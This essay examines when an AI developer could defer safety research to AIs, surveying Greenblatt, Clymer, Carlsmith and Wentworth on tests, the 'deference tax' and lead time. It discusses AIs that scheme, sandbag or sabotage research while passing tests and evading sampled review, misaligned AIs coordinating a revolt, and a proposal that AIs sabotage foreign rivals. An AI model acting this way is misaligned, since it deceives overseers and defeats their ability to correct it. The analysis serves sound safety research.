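Even if nothing is distorting the tests, the developer needs tests that show how its AIs handle strategy and conceptual research, and Greenblatt suggests several kinds.

| Kind of test | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Research in a comparable field | An AI whose training data leaves out recent string theory tries to make progress in it, and specialists compare the result with what they know | It takes a lot of work to set up, and resembles strategic decisions less closely |
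| Trial work | The AI does real safety research, starting with smaller problems | People can judge only part of the work |
| Interviews and exams | The AI explains what it would do in an unusual case | The questions are narrow, and the AI can easily tell that it is in a test |
| Tempting situations | The AI gets an easy chance to cheat | It reveals crude misconduct more readily than poor judgement |

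Unpublished research could be especially useful for testing AIs, because they can't have read it. Greenblatt mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose unpublished work may resemble the hardest safety research. A developer could see whether its AIs reproduce the findings or improve on them. The developer could also take an AI that had never trained on forecasting, give it a large budget, and ask it to predict events as well as it could. The outcomes would show how accurate the forecasts were, and to do well the AI would have to work out for itself how to become a good forecaster.

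Running long tests is feasible. If the AIs will have five months to work after handoff, a developer could give them a one-month project first. At 50 times human speed, each AI would do about four years of work in that month. But people would then have to review that work. Greenblatt calls this the main difficulty, because checking conceptual work isn't much quicker than doing it and could take people many months or years. Hiring more reviewers helps only if they can divide up the work, and a long argument whose parts depend on one another is hard to divide. In some fields, such as philosophy, extra effort may not make the verdict more accurate at all.

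The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how a developer can evaluate a piece of research by studying what kind of AI produced it, instead of judging the work directly. Similarly, a reader deciding whether to believe a string theory textbook can look at who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it, instead of working through its claims. The developer could, for example, train an AI on the easiest physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check. If it does well, that is some evidence about how it will do on even harder problems that people can't check.

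Ideally, Greenblatt would like a graph showing how well AIs behave as tasks become longer and harder to check, and as the supervision they had in training gets weaker. He doesn't expect such clean measurements. A developer would have to extend the graph well beyond the last point it could measure, and it can't safely test some decisions, such as letting an AI build a more powerful successor or lobby a government.

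### Improving the AIs without overfitting

Once it has tests, the developer changes how it trains its AIs, keeps the changes that raise the scores, and repeats. This risks overfitting, where scores rise but the AIs get no better at the work the tests are supposed to represent. Overfitting can happen even if the AIs never train on the tests. Suppose a developer tries 20 training methods that are all equally good, and random error typically moves each score by 5 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 9 points too high on average, so the developer will see an improvement where there was none.

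To guard against this, Greenblatt recommends holding back tests of a different kind and preferring methods people have some reason to expect to work. A developer could also rehearse the whole process with deliberately weak supervision. It would choose the training method that looked best to poor graders, have better graders mark the result, and see how far the score fell. The drop would give it an idea of how much its real scores might overstate how good its AIs are.

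Each round of improvement takes computing power for training and testing. It also uses up tests, because a test becomes a poor check on developers' choices once it has guided many of them. Developers can save money by using cheap, rough measures in most rounds and running the expensive tests only occasionally. They can also try methods on weaker AIs, but must then check that the results carry over to stronger ones. Greenblatt suspects that human labour may cost more than computing.

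AIs can write the code and run the experiments, but they can't as easily take over judging whether an improvement is real, because a developer that relied on them for this would already be deferring to them. Greenblatt expects the testing to be a "huge mess" if a developer has to do it all in a rush, partly because it depends on human labour and good taste. He is also very uncertain how to turn the results into an estimate of the chance that deference would go well.

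### Clymer's conditions for deferring

Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, argues in his essay on passing the buck to AI that deferring improves safety if the AIs are at least as trustworthy as the people they replace, and at least as competent at everything that matters for safety. Human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and sometimes act in bad faith, so keeping them isn't automatically the cautious choice.

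Clymer thinks that developers can establish an AI's competence fairly easily with behavioural tests, but he expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish. He calls an AI trustworthy if its behaviour in tests is representative, in every way that matters for safety, of how it will behave when people rely on it. He offers four arguments that developers could use, separately or together, to show that their AIs are trustworthy.

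The developer could argue that its AIs are aligned and will stay aligned until they have finished the task. It would need evidence that they behave well in similar conditions and aren't faking that behaviour. If the task is much larger than any test, the AIs would have to keep testing one another on harder and harder work as they went along. Clymer compares their alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but falls out after a large one. He doesn't know whether the comparison holds but thinks the AIs could investigate it as well as people could.

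The developer could argue instead that safeguards operated by the AIs themselves would hold even if the AIs were misaligned. Clymer points out that Nicolae Ceaușescu stayed in power in Romania for nearly a decade although most of the country hated him, because it is hard for people to coordinate a revolt. Misaligned AIs might find it hard too, and so keep working long enough to build better-aligned successors. But he acknowledges that AIs may be similar enough to predict one another's actions, which would make a revolt easier.

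A different argument is that more human research would hardly change the decision. Suppose AIs have already done the equivalent of several years of research, under human supervision, into whether the developer should defer. People read samples of the record and find that the AIs worked as honest experts would have. If the AIs conclude that the developer should defer, people may gain little by spending more years on the same question. The argument works only if reviewers can check each part of the research without understanding the whole.

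Finally, the developer could give AIs reasons to behave well, much as employees follow rules to keep their jobs and reputations. For instance, it might reward them for reporting each other and make sure they have different goals, so that one AI wouldn't gain from another's success. Clymer considers this weaker than the other arguments but cheap enough to be worth adding.

The case for full deference depends mostly on the argument from alignment. Clymer expects safeguards to fail eventually as AIs become more capable. Greenblatt doubts that an approach based mostly on safeguards could work for full deference, because the AIs would be deciding the overall strategy and people couldn't tell whether the AIs were deliberately doing it badly. The argument from more research depends on reviewers noticing sabotage in work they have only sampled.

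### How much a clean record proves

Successful tests, however many, can only put an upper bound on an AI's failure rate. If an AI fails each test independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

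After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The developer might well want a bound of one in a million, which would take about three million tests. If 100,000 AIs each make 100 decisions that could cause a disaster, a failure rate of one in a million would still produce about ten disasters across those ten million decisions. If an expert took an hour to grade each test, grading three million would take 1,500 years of full-time work.

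The calculation also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, the bound is ten times weaker, about 30/n. On hard-to-check tasks, nobody knows what share of failures graders notice, so a clean record gives no definite bound. The same arithmetic applies to people who read samples of an AI's research. If an AI has sabotaged one passage in 10,000 and a reviewer reads 100 of them at random, the reviewer has a 1% chance of finding it. Clymer would use other AIs to direct reviewers to the most suspicious passages, which helps if those AIs can recognise the sabotage.

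Rare decisions need a less strict bound. If the AIs will design ten successors and each design has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. A developer that accepted this risk would need only 300 tests without a failure, but each test would have to resemble designing a successor. Each could take the AIs months and need a long review by people, and a realistic version might be too dangerous to run.

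Scheming undermines the calculation more completely, because it breaks the assumption that the tests are representative. An AI that will misbehave only when it can get away with it will pass three million tests as easily as 300. A perfect record can even be slight evidence of scheming. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI is scheming, and that a schemer would certainly pass all the tests, while an honest AI would have an 80% chance. If the AI passes, the chance that it is scheming rises to about 12%.

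A developer therefore can't replace the first step in Greenblatt's strategy with testing. It needs some other reason to believe that its AIs aren't scheming, such as evidence about how training shapes their goals or about what goes on inside them. Once it has that, a clean record is much stronger evidence that the AIs are trustworthy.

### Can people outsource work they can't evaluate?

Some critics doubt that people could supervise any of this well enough. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) compares the supervisors to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client doesn't understand. People who hand alignment research to an AI without understanding it themselves would similarly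 not know what to ask for, and might misread what they got.

Someone without expertise would also have trouble finding a good expert, because it takes some expertise to tell one from a confident fraud. An AI developer may therefore not know which behaviour to reward in training. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts its answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

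If people can't tell that something has gone wrong, they can't fix it by trying again. This is a serious objection to Greenblatt's third step, which depends on seeing failures and correcting them. Wentworth advises people to learn more about how to align AIs much smarter than themselves, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps. The 3/n calculation supports him. If training raised the share of failures that graders noticed from one in ten to one in two, the same set of tests would give a bound five times tighter.

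A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that checking an idea is generally easier than coming up with it. If that were mostly false, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. The reviewer still asked how anyone would know that good behaviour in training carried over to alignment research, and worried that a reckless company might ask its AI for advice and get a reckless plan. I think the reply works well for a mathematical proof but much less well for a strategy, where a reader may need most of the author's knowledge to see what is missing.

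In the comments on Clymer's essay, Yudkowsky pressed him on the same problem. He imagined a funding organisation whose judges always award essay prizes to writers who reassure them about AI. An AI that learned from those prizes would learn to be reassuring, and he asked how it could ever learn to tell the judges they were wrong.

Clymer agreed that training an AI to repeat people's current opinions would fail. He proposed training it to imitate how sensible people change their opinions in response to new evidence, and then letting it work for much longer than they could. For example, he described an AI that faithfully simulates an expert working for three months. Copies of it build and check a simulation of six months' work, which leads to one of twelve months, and so on. Each step is small, so the AIs have a better chance of catching any change for the worse.

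Getting from three months to 32 years takes seven doublings. If each doubling independently had a 95% chance of preserving the AI's alignment, all seven would succeed about 70% of the time. One commenter objected that several people working for three months can't generally do what one person could do in six, because some thinking has to happen in sequence. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best available and said he had used it only to make the disagreement concrete.

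Yudkowsky objected mainly to the first simulation. He thought an AI able to imitate an expert of that calibre would already be capable enough to become dangerous. Clymer replied that preventing this was most of the problem people had to solve, and that they could study it experimentally. His answer makes the later steps more plausible, but the first AI still has to be honest, and its good judgement has to carry over from work that people can check.

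Another commenter asked what a developer should do when it catches an AI scheming, since training the AI until the warning signs disappear may only teach it to hide them. A reply suggested discarding the AI and trying a different training method. How well this works depends on how many training methods produce schemers. Suppose a detector flags 90% of schemers and 10% of other AIs. If half of all methods produce schemers, the developer needs about two attempts to get an AI that passes, and that AI has a 10% chance of being a schemer. If 99% of methods produce schemers, the developer needs about nine attempts, and the AI that passes is still about 92% likely to be a schemer.

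### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith accepts that people are poor at evaluating some alignment research, but he doesn't think they have to begin with that research. In some work, progress means improving a number, such as how often an AI cheats. Other work resembles ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics help settle disputes. In conceptual research, people have little to rely on except thinking and argument, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that developers can automate that part about as well as biology or physics.

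They could then use the automated researchers to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For example, a developer could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reach those results. Researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance helped readers find them. They could also build a simulated society, ask AIs to predict its future, and run it forward to check the predictions. An AI that did well in such tests would have shown some ability to handle conceptual questions, at least where an answer existed.

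This is a good answer to the claim that outsourcing can't get started, because people can check an experiment without understanding all of alignment, and the results could make them better clients. It is a less complete answer to Wentworth, because somebody still has to judge whether methods that work on string theory or a simulated society will also work on a plan for aligning a superhuman AI. Carlsmith acknowledges that the final case for trusting an AI is partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that people could make it without major conceptual advances, at least for an AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts. People might still supervise such an AI's work, so it would not necessarily be ready for full deference.

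Scheming complicates his proposal too. A scheming AI might do honest work in biology and sabotage alignment research, or hold back good ideas. Success in other sciences would then be poor evidence that the AI was helping with alignment.

Carlsmith thinks the effort could fail for practical reasons even if the AIs aren't scheming. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work for AIs to learn from and few experts to give them feedback. Developers might not do the tedious work of adapting AIs to alignment research, or might not give the resulting AI researchers enough time and computing power. He considers these dangers extremely serious, and the only solution he offers is to do the work and make time for it.

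## How is the cost expressed as effort and time?

Carlsmith's answer is to do the work and make time for it, but he doesn't specify how much work or time a developer needs. For the period after handoff, Greenblatt expresses the work as a tax on capability research and converts that tax into months of lead.

### The deference tax

In Redwood Research's essay on deference, Greenblatt starts with the simplest case, in which a developer has a fixed stock of chips and all its progress comes from better software. It can use the chips to run AIs that think about research problems, or to run experiments. Reaching a new level of capability takes a certain amount of this work. Extra work is needed to keep AIs at that level in the basin of good deference, so that they are still fit to build their own successors. The deference tax is the extra work divided by the work needed to reach the new level.

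If the tax is 100%, the AIs split their effort equally between staying safe to defer to and becoming more capable. If it is 1,000%, they spend ten elevenths of their effort, or about 91%, on safety.

The tax covers only work that capability research wouldn't have required anyway. If the AIs fix a fault because it slows down ordinary research, the repair isn't part of the tax. If no single AI is reliable enough to judge a safety argument, and the developer has twenty of them check it, the additional checking is part of the tax. Greenblatt points out that checks that take this much work have the same effect as having slower AIs.

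It is less clear whether the tax includes the work of making sure each new generation isn't scheming. Greenblatt excludes work that only reduces the chance of serious misalignment from "deference-goodness", the quality the tax is named after. Yet a scheming AI is outside the basin by definition, so the AIs must do this work to stay in it. An estimate that leaves it out could be far too low.

Greenblatt says the tax could be negligible if someone finds methods before handoff that keep working as AIs become more capable. He says it could also be far above 100%, for example ten times the effort spent on capability. He doesn't say how likely either case is, and he doesn't present ten times as an upper limit. He expects the tax to become small eventually, though the AIs may have to put in a lot of extra effort before then.

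A high tax can have two causes. The first AIs may have poor judgement about research and have to improve themselves before they can do much else. Better preparation would help with that. Or alignment may be harder to advance than capability, however good the first AIs are, and then the tax stays high until somebody finds a method that takes less effort.

The performance tax that Leike described in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* affects a finished product. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safeguards that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. A company whose product carries a performance tax may lose customers to a rival with a less aligned model. Under the deference tax, a developer may end up with AIs as capable as its rival's, but it gets them later.

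### From effort to months of lead

We can convert the tax into time by dividing the progress after handoff into stages. Stage i would take tᵢ months if the developer put all its effort into capability. With a tax of xᵢ, the stage takes 1 + xᵢ times as much effort. The developer can't increase its effort per month, so the stage takes (1 + xᵢ)tᵢ months, or xᵢtᵢ months longer. A tax of 100% therefore adds one month to a one-month stage, and a tax of 1,000% adds ten months.

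Now suppose a rival starts some months behind and goes through the same stages without the tax. Both have to do the same capability work, so the developer stays ahead as long as the delays from the tax add up to less than its lead.

The AIs can also extend the lead, for example by persuading a government to slow the rival down. Let bᵢ be the number of months they gain this way during stage i, and assume they can use this time only from the next stage onwards. The reserve the developer needs at handoff is then the largest value, over all stages k, of

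(x₁t₁ + … + xₖtₖ) − (b₁ + … + bₖ₋₁).

The first bracket is the total delay up to the end of stage k, and the second is the time gained before that stage began. Greenblatt gives no formula, but this one follows from his description, in which the AIs must keep gaining enough time to cover the tax.

In an example with invented numbers, each of three stages would take one month without the tax, and the AIs gain one month during the second stage.

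| Stage | Tax | Total delay by the end of the stage | Time gained before the stage | Reserve needed to get through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 months | 0 | 0.2 months |
| 2 | 100% | 1.2 months | 0 | 1.2 months |
| 3 | 300% | 4.2 months | 1 month | 3.2 months |

The developer needs a reserve of 3.2 months. If the last tax were 600% instead of 300%, the developer would need 6.2 months, so a mistake about one late stage can nearly double the requirement. The AIs might not discover the mistake until they had used more than a month of the reserve.

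The order of the taxes matters too. If the same three taxes came in reverse, with 300% first and 20% last, the total delay would reach 4 months by the end of the second stage, before the extra month became available, so the developer would need a 4-month reserve. Simply subtracting the time gained from the total delay gives 3.2 months in both cases, which is too low for the reverse order.

Greenblatt counts the tax until the AIs are capable enough to stabilise the situation easily or the software-only singularity fizzles out, whichever comes first. He can then express the whole tax as a single amount of time, such as three months. That amount depends on how fast capability advances. If each stage in the example took a week instead of a month, the same taxes would cause a total delay of 4.2 weeks.

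Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considers leads of very different lengths. He imagines ten years for safety work with strong international cooperation, and one to three years with the backing of the US government. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. A reserve of 3.2 months would be a small part of a ten-year lead, but it would use up more than a third of a nine-month lead and would be longer than a two-month lead.

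### How AIs could buy time after handoff

A developer doesn't need to have secured the whole delay by the day of the handoff, because the AIs can gain more time afterward. Redwood Research suggests that the AIs could sabotage foreign rivals or make agreements with them, argue for new policies, and spread better safety methods so that other developers behave more sensibly. How much this helps depends on how capable the AIs are when they need the time. In the example, the extra month reduces the reserve from 4.2 to 3.2 months, but a month gained in the last stage would have come too late to reduce it.

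AIs could also make agreements easier to enforce. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a monitoring AI could inspect a rival's activities in private and report only whether the rival was complying. This might reassure a government that would never let foreign inspectors look at its research. The roadmap also suggests demonstrating what dangerous AIs can do, so that governments become willing to give up more for a delay. Some of its other suggestions, such as weapons research, would themselves be dangerous, especially if the AIs hijacked the weapons.

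Sharing safety methods works best when the tax is low. According to the roadmap, competitors who are racing hard will probably refuse a method that slows them down much. So if the tax is high, the AIs need more time but can't gain much of it by publishing what they know. They would have to rely on regulation that imposes the tax on everyone, or stop their rivals some other way.

The developer should be careful about counting on this time. A government may refuse, or take six months to agree. If the developer doesn't get the extra month in the example, it needs the full 4.2 months. Lobbying and negotiation also take effort, and any effort the AIs divert to them from research adds to the delay in the stage when they do it.

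Greenblatt adds that raising capability faster than the AIs can become confident about alignment can sometimes be safer overall, because they may need to reach a level where they can slow down their rivals. In terms of the formula, they would spend less than the full tax in one stage to gain more time in the next. They would then rely on a successor they had tested less thoroughly than they wanted to.

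### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the developer's total effort is fixed, so any effort put into safety is taken from capability. Economists' models of technological races include a similar trade-off. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises a paper written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, describes competitors who split their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well each of them competes. The model is used to study how the price of computing power changes what competitors spend on safety, whereas the formula here does not allow a developer to buy more chips. If the developer could take chips away from its customers and use them for safety, the delay would be shorter.

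The formula also assumes that progress slows in proportion to the effort a developer takes away from it. In practice, halving the effort may slow research by less than half, because experiments run in parallel partly duplicate each other. Suppose speed depends on the square root of effort, so that a quarter of the effort still gives half the speed. With a tax of 100%, half the effort goes to capability, and a one-month stage takes about 1.4 months instead of the two the formula predicts. For work that has to happen in sequence, the formula can underestimate the delay. If one safety experiment takes three weeks and its result determines the next one, extra chips won't shorten the wait.

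The rival may also be slowed by a tax of its own, in which case only the difference between the two taxes reduces the lead. The *Distillation* describes a case in which Chinese developers progress mainly by using models and algorithms leaked from American companies. Slowing down early would then barely reduce the American leader's lead, because its rivals would slow down with it. But Redwood Research warns that staying slightly ahead may not be enough if attacking is easier than defending. If the developer must always stay at least a month ahead, it should add a month to the reserve.

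Greenblatt acknowledges that no single number can fully describe the lead the AIs need. They can manage with less time by accepting more risk, and some dangers may already be doing harm while they work, in which case finishing sooner is always better. To simplify, he suggests imagining one large danger with a single deadline. The total delay would then only have to fit within the available time by the deadline, and falling behind earlier wouldn't matter.

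### Why the tax changes with capability

A developer that knows the tax at handoff still doesn't know what it will be two generations later. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt asks how much investment in safety any dangerous technology needs at each level of capability. He distinguishes problems that people can solve once from problems that keep coming back.

Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, and engineers can keep using them with little overhead. Computer security has no such solution, because each new kind of system gives attackers new ways in. Many problems need one major solution and then some permanent upkeep. If alignment is mostly a problem that people can solve once, the tax might be 300% in the first one-month stage and almost nothing after that, so the AIs would lose about three months in total. If it is an ongoing problem with a steady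 tax of 100%, they would also lose three months over three stages, but ten months over ten.

Cotton-Barratt argues that the tax will usually rise to a peak and then fall. A weak technology needs little safety work, and once nothing important is left to discover about a technology, the only safety work left is running it safely. In between, people have to do unfinished safety research as well as maintain the safeguards. He thinks the height of the peak probably matters most for whether people manage to keep up the safety work, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and how high the tax remains afterwards. If capability rises in a large jump, nearly all new work may have to go into safety for a while.

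He also expects the tax for AI to peak when AIs are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right, a developer that hands off to AIs about as capable as top human experts will do so before the peak. The AIs will have to do the extra work at the peak themselves, and the developer's experience with the first generation may make the tax look lower than it will become. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason not to assume that the tax will stay at its initial level.

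Cotton-Barratt's figures aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's, because he adds up all the investment so far, while Greenblatt compares the efforts needed for a particular level of capability. In the three-stage example, leaving out everything spent before handoff, Cotton-Barratt's measure would be 20% after the first stage, 60% after the second and 140% after the third. The 140% figure describes the same work as the 300% tax, though it sounds much milder.

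The tax also depends on how much risk people accept. Cotton-Barratt imagines a separate curve for each level of risk, with higher taxes at lower levels of risk. When people understand a technology well, the curves may be close together, because a little more effort makes it much safer. For AI they may be far apart, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. If accepting more risk halved every tax in the example, the reserve would fall from 3.2 months to 1.1, and a developer running out of time would be strongly tempted to accept that risk.

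The AIs might also reduce the average tax by using expensive, very safe agents only for the less than 1% of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe, as *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes. If those agents cost ten times as much as ordinary ones (an invented figure) and did 1% of the work, the total cost would rise by only 9%. This is promising for everyday uses of AI but less so after handoff, because much of the AIs' work then contributes to building successors, and somebody has to judge correctly which parts of it are dangerous.

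### Why cheaper thinking might lower the tax

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, gives a reason to hope the tax will fall over time. He expects safety work to benefit more from thinking, and less from computing power for experiments, than capability work does. As AIs improve, a developer can get more thinking out of the same chips, so work that depends mostly on thinking takes fewer resources.

Suppose that reaching the next level of capability takes 10 units of chip time for thinking and 90 for experiments, while keeping the AIs safe to defer to takes 80 for thinking and 20 for experiments. Each takes 100 units in total, so the tax is 100%. If better AIs can do the same thinking with a tenth of the chip time, capability takes 91 units and safety takes 28. The tax falls to about 31%, though the AIs do as much safety work as before.

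If the proportions were swapped, the tax would rise to 325%. Greenblatt offers no data on which case is closer to the truth, and the relative returns to the two kinds of research are in dispute. The example also assumes that each generation needs the same amount of safety thinking. More capable successors may need much more, and thinking that takes little time or effort is of little use if the AIs do it badly on questions nobody can check.

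### Why preparation needs a separate account

The deference tax is a poor measure of what the developer has to do before handoff. If the developer pauses capability work during the preparation, as the AI 2040 roadmap recommends, the tax is undefined because the safety effort is divided by zero. The developer has to estimate the preparation directly in months.

Before handoff, human review also limits how fast the work can go, and Greenblatt expects the preparation to take at least a few months. Doubling the number of chips won't halve the time a person needs to follow an argument, and a software-only singularity won't shorten it either. After handoff, the AIs can work as fast as their chips and experiments allow.

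The developer therefore has to add the two periods. If preparation takes four months and the AIs then need 3.2 months in reserve, the developer needs a lead of 7.2 months when it stops raising capability. AIs working under human control may gain some time during preparation, but any time the AIs gain after handoff comes too late to help with preparation.

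## How can the cost be estimated in advance?

The 7.2 months in that example came from invented numbers. A developer would need real estimates before its first handoff, when it would have no data from an earlier one. It could divide the amount of work by the speed of its AIs, compare alignment research with capability research, ask experts, or extrapolate from weaker AIs. Each method requires at least one number that nobody yet knows how to measure.

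### Dividing the work by the speed

The most direct method is to estimate how long people would take to do all the work, then divide by how many times faster AIs would do it. The result is the time the AIs need. A developer that already knows its deadline can instead divide the human time by the time available to find how fast its AIs have to be.

A forum post from September 2026, which condenses Greenblatt's case for deference into a diagram, starts from a deadline. It supposes that a rival is three months from a software-only singularity, and that a responsible company has to build extremely powerful AIs safely before then. This might take 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress at the usual human pace. To fit that into three months, the AIs doing the work would have to make progress 100 to 500 times as fast as people do.

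The author then estimates where that speed could come from. AIs might think 50 times as fast as people. Going from 1,000 human researchers to 100,000 AIs might speed up progress another 10 to 20 times, and working around the clock might triple the pace again. Multiplied together, these factors would make the work 1,500 to 3,000 times faster, at least three times the speed required. At that rate, 125 years of work would take between two weeks and a month.

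But the factors multiply only if they are independent, and some of them probably aren't. If the factor of 50 comes from comparing a year of an AI's output with a year of a researcher's, it already includes the nights and weekends, and leaving out the separate factor of three reduces the total to between 500 and 1,000. Running each copy faster also leaves fewer chips for running more copies.

The factor for extra copies is already cautious, since 100 times as many workers produce only 10 to 20 times as much progress. Progress therefore grows with the number of workers raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.65. If the power were 0.3, the extra copies would make progress only four times faster. Multiplying by the factor of 50 for thinking speed would give a total of 200, enough for the 25-year workload but not for the 125-year one.

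Running more copies of an AI doesn't help when each idea depends on the one before. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person gets through 12.5 years of consecutive thought in three months. If the longest chain of dependent ideas would take people 20 years, the company will miss its three-month deadline even with a million AIs.

The calculation also doesn't account for the quality of the work, which running AIs 50 times faster wouldn't improve. According to the post, AIs noticeably worse than people at conceptual reasoning wouldn't stay on track, because conceptual work can't easily be split into pieces that weaker AIs could handle.

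### What a small share of human work does

Even if AIs reach the required speed, people may still have to approve decisions or read results. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. If people do a share h of the work at their normal speed and AIs do the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

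For AIs that work 500 times as fast as people, the formula gives these results.

| Share of the work people still do | Overall speed-up | Time for 25 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 times | 18 days |
| 0.1% | 334 times | 27 days |
| 1% | 83 times | 3.6 months |
| 5% | 19 times | 16 months |
| 10% | 10 times | 2.5 years |

If people keep just 1% of the 25-year workload, the company misses its three-month deadline. Faster AIs wouldn't help, because the people's share alone takes three months. The 125-year workload would take AIs at this speed the full three months, so people couldn't do any of it.

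The formula assumes that the AIs wait while people work. If the AIs can do other work in the meantime, the job takes only as long as whichever is slower, the AIs' work or the people's. The AIs then risk building on a result that a reviewer later rejects.

The same arithmetic applies to individual skills. Redwood Research suggests that making AIs extraordinarily good at a narrow skill, such as mathematical proof, might be useful, but expects that another skill would usually soon become the bottleneck.

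In the September post, whether the company should defer at all depends on how fast it needs to work. The author thinks that supervising AIs closely enough to stop a scheming one is about as hard as doing the work. Better methods of supervision, such as having AIs debate each other in front of human judges, might let the company work ten times faster, but not a hundred. If it needs to work a hundred times faster, it has to defer or miss the deadline.

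The author admits, however, that the range of 100 to 500 is an assumption and that the true ratio might be only 10, in which case supervised AIs might be enough. With the same deadline, a ratio of 10 means two and a half years of work instead of at least 25. The workload is the least reliable input because people can't list all the discoveries that an unsolved problem will require.

### Speed before handoff

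People still supervise the work during preparation, so the speed-ups are much smaller. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* reports an estimate, probably Greenblatt's, that safety research will go about three times as fast on average while AIs speed up the labour in capability research from 3 to 15 times. One version of the estimate raises the capability figure to the power of 0.6, so 3 becomes 1.9 and 15 becomes 5.1.

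Thomas Larsen, Greenblatt's co-author on the roadmap, is 80% confident that AIs at the minimum handoff capability would speed up AI research by 5 to 100 times. Under the same rule, they would speed up safety research by 2.6 to 16 times. Preparation that would take people two years alone would then take between six weeks and nine months. Six weeks may be too optimistic, because the *Distillation* says that safety research will probably lag further behind once the speedup in AI research passes 15 times.

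In a forum comment, Greenblatt uses similar speeds to estimate how much research a developer could get done in time. He imagines that AIs capable enough for handoff arrive in late 2030. Two years before that, he expects safety research to start going about 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI, rising to about four times as fast in the second year. Those two years would produce about 6.5 years' worth of research if the AIs aren't scheming. A developer would still have to find out whether that is enough.

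### Comparing alignment with capability

Greenblatt's comment also describes a method that depends less on how fast AIs are. The method is to estimate how much thinking it takes to move from one level of capability to the next, and how much it takes to get from knowing how to align AIs at the first level to knowing how to align them at the second. Dividing the alignment work by the capability work gives roughly the deference tax for that step. Faster or more numerous AIs mostly speed up both kinds of research, so they don't change the ratio much.

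He considers a company that never slows down and spends 5% of its resources on safety, not counting safety work that pays for itself commercially. The other 95% goes to capability, so alignment keeps up only if each alignment step takes at most a nineteenth as much work as the matching capability step. If the two steps take equal work, the company will have done about 5% of the alignment work when the more capable AI is ready.

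To see whether alignment could keep up with capability, Greenblatt supposes that more than 100,000 AIs just capable enough for handoff would each need to do the equivalent of 20 years' work to find a way to align much more capable AIs, three standard deviations above them. At 40 times human speed, this would take six months. He thought it about 65% likely that capability would reach the higher level before this work was finished.

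The AIs doing the alignment research would also improve along the way. Greenblatt guesses that they might effectively work three times as fast after the first standard deviation and ten times as fast after the second. He concludes that alignment would keep up as long as the whole climb took more than about 0.05 years, or two and a half weeks. The arithmetic gives about three weeks if their speed rises smoothly, and about five and a half if it rises only at each full standard deviation.

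Either way, the time falls from six months to weeks entirely because of a guess about how much better the AIs would become at alignment research. If they improved at capability research but not at hard-to-check work, the time would stay at six months. Greenblatt calls the model badly oversimplified, and says he hadn't analysed the question properly before and expected that doing so would make him more worried.

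Greenblatt's calculation also depends on how much work is needed, which is unknown. He had earlier described a million AIs working for 100 years each, which a commenter noted was 50 times the labour he was now assuming. Greenblatt replied that the larger figure was only an example, but that both were within his margin of error for the amount needed. At 40 times human speed, 100 years of work takes two and a half years instead of six months.

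Another commenter doubted that, once AIs could be trusted not to scheme, alignment research would be much harder to advance than capability research, which would also need good judgement on hard-to-check tasks. Greenblatt answered that capability researchers get clearer feedback, partly because schemers try to avoid being studied. The commenter replied that much alignment research doesn't need real schemers, and that capability research may have to deal with longer tasks.

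They did agree that capability research gets better feedback today. The commenter thought this was mainly because capability researchers can work on existing AIs, while alignment researchers are mostly waiting for future ones, and expected the gap to shrink. If that's right, a ratio measured now would overstate the future cost of alignment. But the ratio may not improve much if Greenblatt is right about scheming.

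Unlike separate estimates, the comparison accounts for obstacles that slow both capability and alignment research. For instance, if researchers can learn little about large systems from small experiments, both will advance slowly. A developer that sees slow progress in capability shouldn't assume it has plenty of time, because alignment may be slow for the same reason. Greenblatt mostly agreed, but noted that capability could advance quickly while alignment remained hard if intelligence has a simple core that someone could discover from first principles.

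A developer would have trouble measuring the ratio. It can record how much labour and computing power it used to raise an AI's score on a set of programming tasks, but it has no comparable measure of alignment. It also can't be sure it has finished a step until the more capable AI exists.

### Asking experts

When there is little to measure, a developer can ask people who have thought about the problem. In structured expert judgement, several experts answer the same precisely worded questions, give ranges instead of single numbers, and explain their reasons. A developer might ask how many months of preparation its AIs need, how likely those AIs are to be scheming, and how much an extra month would reduce the risk. It would then have a record of where the experts disagree.

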